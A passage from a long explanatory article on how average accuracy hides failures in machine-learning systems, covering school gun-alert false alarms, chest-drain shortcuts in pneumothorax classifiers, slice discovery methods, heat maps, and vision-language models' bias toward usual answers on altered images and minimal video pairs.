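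Correctly cancelling a false alert doesn't help if people still act on it. Suppose that each alert also goes to 12 people who have no part in the review, and that for each alert, each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. At ten false alarms a day, that causes about four needless police calls a year, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. The harm of a false alert, $c$ in the formula above, is then greater than a minute of a reviewer's time, and the best threshold is higher than Omnilert's argument implies.

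In the radio interview that Omnilert summarises, Henry said the system "works 100% of the time". This can be true only of passing on possible threats, not of how many guns the software finds, and it leaves out what people do with the alerts. The company told WMAR-2 News that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled".

Henry's office recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff twice a year. Sending fewer messages would leave fewer chances for a mistake like the principal's. Training is a weaker safeguard because staff must remember a procedure they rarely use while they believe a student may be armed.

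The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes a check that depends less on memory. The system would record every cancellation in the police dispatch software, and dispatchers would have to confirm an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, a dispatcher would have seen that the alert had been cancelled at least 15 minutes earlier, whether the principal had overlooked the cancellation or overridden it.

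## Collapsed lungs and chest drains: failures that average accuracy hides

Hospitals have thousands of X-rays of collapsed lungs for testing a classifier, whereas school districts have almost no real guns for measuring a detector's recall. But a single result for all those X-rays can still hide a group of patients on whom the classifier does badly.

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained to recognise 14 chest conditions on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces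 it had missed showed no drain, and then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

The classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to earlier published results. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

The overall figure mostly reflects performance on treated patients, who made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. An alert adds little for a patient with a drain, because doctors have already found the problem, but it could save a patient with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal. A hospital that bought the software because of the 0.87 would find that it performs much worse on untreated patients, who need it most.

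The published numbers don't quite fit together. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same X-rays of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be the average of the two values weighted by group size, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. They may have used different comparison X-rays for each group, but they don't report whether they did. The 80% is also uncertain. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used labels from radiologists and non-experts for the same collection and found drains in only 49.5% of men's pneumothorax X-rays and 42.8% of women's.

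### Whether the classifier used the drain

A lower AUROC for untreated patients doesn't prove that the classifier relied on drains. Doctors may leave small leaks undrained, and these are harder to see. The labels could also favour the treated group. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some X-rays taken after treatment still carry a positive label. If the lung has already re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible sign that agrees with the label.

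Olesen and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained their own networks on CXR14 and on CheXpert, another public collection. The networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains, and in CheXpert they did so even for patients without a pneumothorax.

Olesen and colleagues also offer an explanation for a difference in accuracy between men and women. In CheXpert, drains appeared in about half of the pneumothorax X-rays of both sexes, but among X-rays without a pneumothorax, they appeared in 23.0% of men's and 14.7% of women's. A rule that called every drain a pneumothorax would therefore raise more false alarms for men, and its AUROC would be 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. The real networks' AUROC also differed significantly between the sexes, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers made drains equally common in men and women in the test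 set. This makes drains a likely cause of much of the difference, though it doesn't prove that the difference vanished.

### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several kinds of case that nobody has marked separately, and a model can do much worse on some of them than on others.

Average accuracy can also hide failures that don't involve a shortcut. A classifier for hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Another classifier, which separated normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints, had an AUROC of 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.98 for X-rays with metal implants, even though these were uncommon, because metal is easy to see. For worn joints, where the signs of wear are faint, it was 0.76. Poor labels probably contributed,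 since the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

A more recent paper, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, found similar gaps in classifiers tested on patches of mammograms. The classifiers were more likely to miss an abnormality when there was architectural distortion (a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue), even after the analysis accounted for breast density, race and age.

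Developers need subgroup labels to measure such a gap, for instance as worst-group accuracy. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* states that subgroup evaluation is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and that test data must include the information needed to identify the subgroups.

That information can be hard to get. CheXpert does not include drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a small labelled subset to train a drain classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. The researchers then kept only the X-rays that the classifier scored very high or very low. The study therefore depended on this classifier, which could have faults of its own.

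Oakden-Rayner and colleagues recommend listing the important subgroups in advance and labelling them in the test set, which is much less work than relabelling the training set. But the list includes only the subgroups someone thought of, and new treatments can make it out of date.

### What an average can lose

Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on most of its inputs and accuracy $b$ on a subgroup that makes up a share $q$ of the test set. Its overall accuracy is

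$$A = (1-q)a + qb = a - q(a-b)$$

In a test of 10,000 clips with 20 cockfights, $q$ is 0.002. If the model labels 95% of the other clips correctly and gets every cockfight wrong, its overall accuracy is 94.81%, only 0.19 percentage points lower than if it had also labeled 95% of the cockfights correctly.

Chance alone can change the result by more than that. For $n$ randomly chosen clips, the standard error, which measures how far an accuracy typically lies from its true value, is

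$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.948 \times 0.052}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 points. A model with no particular weakness on cockfights could easily score 94.8% too. For the loss to be twice the standard error, the test would need more than 50,000 clips. Even then, the developers would notice it only if they already knew that the accuracy should have been 95%, and nothing in the result would point to cockfights.

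Testing the subgroup directly takes far fewer clips. If the model labelled 95% of cockfights correctly, it would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting three randomly chosen ones all wrong, so three errors out of three would be strong evidence of a problem. This only works if someone thinks to test cockfights separately.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Adding more test data of the same kind doesn't expose a shortcut, because a random split gives the test set the same accidental patterns as the training set. If a classifier relies on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs, a larger test set from CXR14 would only give a more precise estimate of its inflated accuracy.

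Two models with equal test scores can also have learned different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, the equation $x + y = 10$ has many solutions, including 5 and 5, and 1 and 9.

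The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on severely damaged versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks, in points |
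|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary pictures. On pixelated ones, their scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so most probably scored between 15% and 25%. Scores on ordinary pictures were little help in predicting which networks would do better on pixelated ones.

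Networks with similar average accuracy still made different errors. On average, two of the networks gave different labels to 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Larger networks first trained on 300 million images were more accurate, but a pair of them still disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences among ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, whose accuracy varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. The results were weaker for ten copies of a skin-disease classifier. Their accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall, but for most of those types the extra variation could have been chance.

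Underspecification differs from structural failures, in which a misleading cue raises the test score. If surgeons draw around suspicious moles before photographing them, the ink reflects some of their judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. The classifier that does best on such photographs has to use the ink. Chest drains are probably a similar case.

If several rules score equally well, developers can train several networks and keep one that passes additional tests. But if the cue raises the score, any network that trains well will tend to use it, so developers have to change the data or the training method.

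### Reading the errors

The simplest way to look for an unknown fault is to sort the errors with a confusion matrix and then look at the images in each cell. In a hypothetical test of 100 pneumothoraces, 80 with drains and 20 without, a classifier finds 76 of those with drains and 8 of those without. The matrix groups the 16 missed cases in one cell and doesn't separate them by drain, but a radiologist who looks at the images may notice that 12 of them have no drain.

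This is roughly how the problem with drains came to light. The method needs true labels and somebody who knows what the pictures show. It can also fail when the group is a small part of its cell of the confusion matrix. If a classifier raises 500 false alarms for car crashes and 20 of them are cockfights, someone who checks 25 of the 500 will probably see no more than one cockfight.

Looking up a misclassified image's nearest neighbours in embedding space can help show what it has in common with the training data. Suppose the classifier reports a pneumothorax in a healthy chest with a drain. If the ten training X-rays with the closest embeddings all show drains, the classifier may be relying on the drain. But those patients may also have been lying in bed, connected to the same monitors, so the neighbours alone can't show which of these features the classifier used.

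The embedding may also leave out the differences that cause failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variations that don't help it predict the label, such as small differences in how a machine takes an X-ray. Those variations can still make the network less accurate. Cases that fail because of them may then be scattered among cases that don't, so searching for neighbours or clusters won't group them.

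### Heat maps and their limits

A heat map colours the parts of a picture according to how much they contributed to a label's score. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score and divides it backwards through the network. Suppose the raw score for "horse" is 6, with 4 contributed by one unit and 2 by another. The method assigns those amounts to the two units, then divides each unit's amount among the units that fed into it, and so on down to the pixels. The pixels' values add up to 6.

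Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this method on two classifiers that both recognised horses well. The heat maps for one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The heat maps for the other, an older design that summarises the statistics of small patches, highlighted the bottom left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text there giving the source of the photograph. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing this.

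People can't look at heat maps for thousands of pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that sorts the maps into clusters. For horses, it separated maps that highlighted the animal from maps that highlighted the text or the wooden fences at riding events. It also showed that the neural network had learned to use padding at the edges of pictures as a sign of an aeroplane, a fault the researchers had missed when they inspected the heat maps by eye. The network needed square pictures, so wide or tall ones had been padded, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue.

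In these examples the heat maps led people to a cue they didn't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how reliably that happens. They planted cues in the training pictures, such as a hospital's name tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They knew which of the resulting networks relied on the planted cue.

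They compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a scale on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. For networks that sorted dogs by breed and relied on the tag, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the heat-map method. For networks that didn't rely on it, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81. The maps highlighted the tag in both cases, so a viewer couldn't tell from a map whether the network had used it. When networks relied on blurred backgrounds, the heat maps didn't clearly show it.

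Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heat map, so the heat maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Telling participants about possible cues beforehand didn't change the median for heat maps. It did lower the median to 2 for another method, which measures how strongly a label depends on a named concept, such as stripes, and works only if somebody names the right concept.

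Researchers disagree somewhat about how far these results extend. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of method on this task. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study in which heat maps helped people no more than the nearest training pictures did.

### Finding slices automatically

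A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property, such as all X-rays without a drain. Slice discovery methods search for slices with many errors when nobody has labelled the property.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group pneumothorax X-rays by their embeddings, then compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The method failed on the bone and joint X-rays because metal implants were about equally common in both clusters.

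Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method that also looks at the type of error and suggests a name for each slice. Applied to frames from an invented crash detector, it would work as follows:

1. The developers run the detector on labelled frames that it didn't train on, and record the true label and the prediction for each one. A separate network, CLIP, supplies an embedding for each frame.
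2. The software assumes that the frames come from a fixed number of slices. Each slice has a typical region in embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions.
3. Starting from a rough guess, it calculates how likely each frame is to belong to each slice. It then adjusts the slices to fit their members better, and repeats both calculations until little changes.
4. For each slice, it averages the embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common true label. It compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the phrase that fits best.

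Errors affect the grouping in the third step. Suppose a frame shows no crash, but the detector labelled it "crash". Slices A and B are equally large, and "no crash" is equally common in both. Based on the embedding alone, the frame fits A slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.3 against 0.2. But the detector predicts "crash" for only 5% of the frames in A and for 80% of those in B. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for B, so the frame has a 91% chance of belonging to B. A setting controls how much weight the labels and predictions get. If it is zero, the method groups frames only by appearance, and the chance of belonging to B falls to 40%.

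The subtraction in the fourth step removes what the slice shares with ordinary frames. Suppose the average embedding is (0.8, 0.5) for the slice and (0.8, 0.1) for all frames without a crash. The phrase "a street" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and "a rooster" has (0.1, 0.9). Each phrase's score is found by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the slice average and adding the products, which gives 0.77 for "a street" and 0.53 for "a rooster". Subtracting the average for frames without a crash from the slice average leaves (0, 0.4), and "a rooster" then scores higher, by 0.36 to 0.04.

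To test the method, the researchers built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with known faulty slices. Some slices were rare in training, some had unreliable labels, and some broke a spurious correlation. Domino found the right slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35–41% of the slices, depending on their type.

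Treating each cell of the confusion matrix as a slice worked better than Domino's grouping on photographs that went against a spurious correlation. This makes sense if a shortcut causes most of the errors in a cell, as in the invented example where 12 of 16 missed cases had no drain. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino can give developers a false sense of security because it may miss important slices.

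### Which embedding to search

Researchers disagree about which embedding a slice discovery method should use. Domino used embeddings from CLIP or similar networks, which worked better on photographs than the embedding of the classifier under test. The advantage was much smaller when the classifier relied on a spurious cue, probably because its own embedding then contained that cue. Olesen and colleagues prefer the classifier's own embedding because it contains only information that the last layer could have used.

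They used that approach to find what looks like a new shortcut in a classifier for atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. The slices with the best and worst results seemed to differ in how many X-rays showed heart monitor cables, so they labelled 100 X-rays from each.

| Patients | Cables in the worst slice | Cables in the best slice |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

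We would expect this pattern if cables raised the score for atelectasis. But the researchers weren't radiologists, and cables may be more common in patients who differ in other ways.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) chose CLIP for a different reason. A network may have memorised its few unusual training pictures, so its own embeddings of them can differ from its embeddings of similar new pictures. For each label, they trained a simple linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the original model's correct answers from its errors. The direction that separates the two groups represents the fault, and the pictures and captions furthest along it help to describe it.

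Jain and colleagues tested their method on a model trained to classify faces as old or young, using pictures in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test pictures but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. Among real chest X-rays of patients without fluid around the lungs, the method flagged many taken from front to back, a position common for patients too ill to stand. Front-to-back images made up 38% of these X-rays and 55% of the errors. That works out to an error rate of about 18%, compared with 9% for the other position. The model may have been using the position as a sign of illness. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks for only one direction per label, so it can miss a second fault.

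### What people conclude from a slice

Most slice discovery methods return a set of pictures, and a person has to work out what the pictures have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get this right. They asked 15 computer science students to look at sets of 20 pictures in which a network had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, and to describe where the network did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from the PlaneSpot method, and some were errors chosen at random.

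To check a description, the researchers collected new pictures that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
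| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The three people who saw each slice also often disagreed. They gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two methods, and three different descriptions for 30%.

A clear pattern in the pictures did not show whether a description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all descriptions based on the two methods. For example, suppose a network detects 90% of giraffes whether or not there is a fence in the picture. In 1,000 pictures of giraffes behind fences, it will miss about 100. If the software shows 20 of these errors, every picture will have a fence, and a reasonable person would wrongly blame the fence.

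Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that people test a description on new pictures before acting on it, and that tools also show them counterexamples. In the giraffe example, the 900 pictures in which the network found a giraffe behind a fence would show that the description is wrong.

Some newer methods leave more of this work to software. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model helps propose hypotheses about where a vision model fails, including some about how objects relate to each other. A vision-language model then finds matching examples, and a statistical test checks whether errors are really more common among them. That check addresses the main weakness in the student study. But the language model may be less likely to propose a strange fault, such as blue padding around aeroplanes, than one that people have often written about.

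*CB-SLICE* (2026) criticizes methods that rely on a separate language model for their explanations. It uses classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then calculate the label from those scores. The method finds the concepts that contribute most to errors, groups the errors by their scores for those concepts, and names each group accordingly. The names therefore come from quantities the classifier used. The method only works with classifiers of this design, and its explanations can only use concepts on the list.

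### Testing a suspected cue

The most direct way to test a suspected cue is to change it in a picture and leave the rest alone. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the text out of horse pictures, the older classifier's confidence in "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they added the text to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits established that the older classifier relied on the text, which the heat maps had only suggested.

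Adebayo and colleagues used the same idea to measure whether a network relies on a suspected cue. They added the cue to pictures that the network had not given a particular label, then counted how often its answer changed to that label. They treated the network as relying on the cue if the answer changed in more than 85% of the pictures, and as free of it if the answer changed in fewer than 10%. Background swaps in video apply the same principle to a whole setting.

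To test a pneumothorax classifier, a radiologist could mark the drain in 200 X-rays, and software could fill in the tissue behind it. If the classifier's average score fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the drain would seem to matter. As a control, like the one for the edited cockfight videos, the software should also fill in a strip of the same size elsewhere in each X-ray. If that lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.85, about 0.35 of the 0.4 fall would be due to the drain. The edited strip must also avoid the edge of the collapsed lung, which may be impossible in some X-rays.

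Generated pictures can test cues that are hard to edit. Jain and colleagues found that a deliberately weak classifier did poorly on white cats on grass. They took the CLIP embedding of the phrase "a photo of a cat", shifted it towards the errors or towards the correct answers, and used an image generator to make pictures from the result. Shifting it towards the errors produced white cats on grass. Across all labels, the classifier did worse on pictures made by shifting towards the errors than on those made by shifting towards the correct answers. In a separate experiment, they gave a generator written descriptions of the difficult kinds of picture. They then added 100 of the resulting pictures per label to the training data and retrained the last layer. This improved accuracy on real pictures of those kinds more than adding generic generated pictures did. A generator can introduce its own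 flaws, so a low score on generated pictures needs checking against real ones.

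## Vision-language models and near-identical pictures

Changing one detail of a picture and comparing the answers is also a useful test for vision-language models, which are increasingly used instead of classifiers with fixed label lists. These models remove one possible cause of the cockfight error because they can answer "cockfight" even if the word isn't on a list. But they still confuse some pictures that people can easily tell apart. Sometimes the image network has lost the detail that matters, and sometimes the language model doesn't use that detail and describes what such pictures usually show.

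### Pairs with almost the same embedding

Many vision-language models use CLIP, or a similarly trained network, to turn a picture into embeddings for the language model. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of clearly different pictures to which CLIP gives nearly the same embedding, then asked vision-language models about them.

To find such pairs, the researchers needed a second measure of which pictures differ, so they used DINOv2, an image network from Meta trained on pictures without captions. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP (an angle of less than about 18 degrees) and below 0.6 in DINOv2 (more than about 53 degrees). The pictures came from ImageNet and a large collection of web images.

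The researchers then looked at the pairs and wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. The test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. The models answered each question separately and got credit for a pair only if both answers were right.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's model of late 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Guessing would get 25%, and Google's Gemini was the only other model to do better than guessing. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they would have got 91.4% of the pairs right even if every wrong answer had fallen in a different pair.

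### Why both answers have to be right

A model that guesses between two options gets half the questions right, but it gets both questions in a pair right only a quarter of the time. With $k$ options, the chance of guessing both correctly is $1/k^2$. A model that can't tell the two pictures apart will usually give the same answer for both. If the correct answers are opposites, a model that does this gets one question in each pair right but never both.

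| Invented model | Questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Always gives the same answer to both pictures | 50% | 0% |
| Notices the difference in 40% of pairs, otherwise gives the same answer to both | 70% | 40% |

The second row also describes a model that ignores the pictures and answers from the wording of the question. Scoring single questions would make this model look as good as random guessing, but scoring pairs shows that the pictures didn't affect its answers. An early version of LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP, scored 5.5%, far below random guessing, probably because it gave the same answer to both pictures in most pairs.

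### What captions leave out

The way CLIP learns may explain why it treats these pictures as nearly the same. Suppose one photograph shows a dog facing left, another shows it facing right, and both have the caption "our dog on the lawn". Training moves both pictures' embeddings towards that of the caption, and therefore towards each other. The dog's direction would help match pictures to captions only if captions often mentioned it, and they rarely do. Captions also rarely mention the number of windows on a bus or the angle of a photograph.

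The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested ten CLIP-type networks without a language model. Each network had to match two pictures with two short descriptions. The table shows the original CLIP and two larger successors.

| Network | Weights | All nine kinds | Colour | State, such as wet or dry | Direction | Text in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 0.4 billion | 19.3% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
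| DFN | 1 billion | 39.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| EVA-02 | 5 billion | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

The larger networks did much better on the state of an object and somewhat better on its colour, both of which captions plausibly mention fairly often. They remained poor at telling which way something faced. Each kind of difference has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.7 points, and the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

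Adding a second image network is a more direct test of whether CLIP had lost the details. When the researchers gave LLaVA embeddings from both CLIP and DINOv2, its score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and it followed instructions as well as before. Larger pictures alone raised the score only to 6.0%. The comparison favours DINOv2, because the researchers had chosen pairs that DINOv2 could separate. But MAE, another network trained without captions, was not used to choose the pairs, and it helped a later version of LLaVA almost as much as DINOv2 did. MAE raised the score from 24.7% to 27.3%, and DINOv2 raised it to 28.0%, though these gains amount to only four or five pairs.

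The evidence that CLIP-like encoding also explains GPT-4V's errors is weaker. Across the nine kinds of difference, LLaVA-1.5's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with CLIP's, while GPT-4V's had a correlation of 0.31. The researchers also swapped the order of the two options, which left GPT-4V's score almost unchanged at 40.3%, and concluded that the fault lay in its vision rather than its language model. The swap rules out a bias toward the first option but not a bias toward whichever option is more usual, because a model with that second bias would choose the same answer in either position.

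### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested that preference with pictures of familiar things altered in one detail. For one task, they had an image generator draw common animals from the side and then add a leg. From the results, they kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clear, 23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals. They then asked five vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs the animal had.

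The models correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures, but their average accuracy was 2.1% on the animals with an extra leg. The other tasks used altered logos, flags and games, as well as grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

| What the researchers altered | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Legs of an animal | 2.1% |
| Rows or columns of a game board | 2.3% |
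| Parts of a car or shoe logo | 6.1% |
| Stars or stripes of a flag | 9.3% |
| One cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |

The overall average was 17.05%. This includes the optical illusions, which came with yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get half of them right. The average of the other six tasks was 11.4%.

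On altered pictures, 75.7% of the models' answers matched the usual answer, such as four legs for a dog. Poor counting alone would produce a variety of wrong numbers. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a shoe with four stripes, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points, which suggests the models were relying on what they had learned about the brand. The expected answer can also come from the picture itself. The models could not have learned about the grids online, yet more than half of the wrong counts on them fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

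The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about 100% of the original pictures and 25.1% of the altered ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be 62.6%, which appears better than the 50% expected from guessing. If they had to get both pictures in a pair right, they would score 25.1%, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing.

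The image network may have kept the information about the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings from vision-language models' image networks, and it got the leg count right 95.3% of the time. This test requires a model's internal values, which companies don't provide for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result presumably comes from open models. If it also holds for closed models, a better image network wouldn't help much with this task.

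### When the usual answer is a good guess

A preference for the usual answer works well on ordinary photographs, where what looks like a dog's fifth leg is nearly always a tail or part of another dog. If a model has learned that four-legged dogs are a million times as common as five-legged ones, and the visual evidence in a picture favors five legs by a thousand to one, four legs is still a thousand times as likely as five. The altered pictures make a normally reliable cue misleading, as the background swaps do in video.

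The researchers had asked for a count, though, and a person who sees five legs will usually say so. Some models evidently answered without examining the picture closely. Vo and colleagues give an example of such reasoning: "I am seeing a chicken, so there must be two legs." This could also cause errors in content moderation. Two bodies attacking each other in a ring are usually animals, so a model that relies on what is usual could repeat the apparent mistake made with robot fights on YouTube.

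Several simple remedies did little. Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture helped slightly, and showing them examples of five-legged pumas didn't help. The reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer, reaching about 40% accuracy on some questions, but their accuracy fell when they reasoned for even longer. OpenAI's o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures with a software tool, but it used the tool for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by two points.

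Removing the background worked better, raising average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cutting the share of usual answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Unlike CLIP when it was shown animals in unusual places, these models identified the animal or brand correctly, but the background seems to have strengthened their bias toward the usual number of legs or stripes.

Some errors had causes other than expectation. People under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so hurried people would miss some of the changes too. The models did particularly badly on car logos, scoring 0.4% compared with 17.6% for shoe logos, perhaps because logos on cars are often very small. Two models specially trained to count averaged 36%, so part of the gap reflects how well a model counts.

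### Near-identical videos

Krojer and colleagues applied the idea of pairs to video in 2025 with a test called Minimal Video Pairs. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of 55,000 questions about physical events. Each question goes with two almost identical videos that require different answers. For example, the same hand might push the same cup in both videos, but the cup tips over in only one. A model that recognises the hand and the cup but guesses what happens to the cup will give the same answer twice and get no credit.

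The best model in the study scored 40.2%, people scored 92.9%, and guessing would score 25%. If the model got one question right in every pair it failed, its accuracy on single questions could have been as high as 70.1%, which would look like a fair result on an ordinary test.

Researchers can also detect shortcuts without using pairs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which a model receives only the text of the question, only one frame, or the frames in shuffled order. Some researchers now use these tests to filter older question sets, removing questions that models can answer without following the video. The survey also names TimeBlind, a newer test that uses near-identical videos.

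Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) point out in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* that a model can also answer a question about a collision correctly from regularities in the text, without locating the collision in the video. They therefore test models on 1,560 clips by asking what happened, when and where, and repeat the questions with shuffled or partly hidden frames. A moderation system could use a similar check. If a model labels a video "car crash" but points to a moment when two birds collide, a reviewer can see the mistake immediately.

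Researchers can test the image network without the language model to find out which one causes the errors. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adapts Minimal Video Pairs in this way. The researchers leave the video network unchanged, train a simple classifier on its embeddings to recognise physically possible events, and give credit only when the classifier is right about both videos in a pair. Adding a language model would have required more training, so the test would no longer have measured only what was already in the embeddings.

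Testing with pairs of near-identical videos doesn't rule out every shortcut. Editing one video to make the other may leave blurred edges, and a model that has learned to detect blur could pass the test without recognizing what happens in the video. Whoever makes a pair also has to know which detail to change.

### Which weaknesses have shrunk

These scores come from models of 2023 to 2025, so they don't show how well the leading models of 2026 perform. Models had already made some progress in that period. Larger CLIP-type networks had become much better at judging the state of an object, and all five models in Vo and colleagues' study identified familiar things without error. Reasoning for longer also made the models less likely to default to the usual answer, even when it didn't make them more accurate.

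Larger and newer models weren't reliably less likely to favor the usual answer. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, tended to do worse than the smaller ones. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which were new when the study ended, made errors similar to those of the first five models.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* that vision-language models still often rely more on language cues than on what a picture shows. They say earlier studies of the cause reached conflicting conclusions because it is hard to trace how the bias spreads inside a model. They divide the path from picture to answer into four stages and measure at each stage how strongly the language model predicts a particular word and how much of the picture's content the words cover. If the method works, developers could see at which stage a correct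 count of five legs becomes an answer of four.

### Meta's change in moderation

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies for this work (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools Meta was testing build on large language models, and names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied human moderators.

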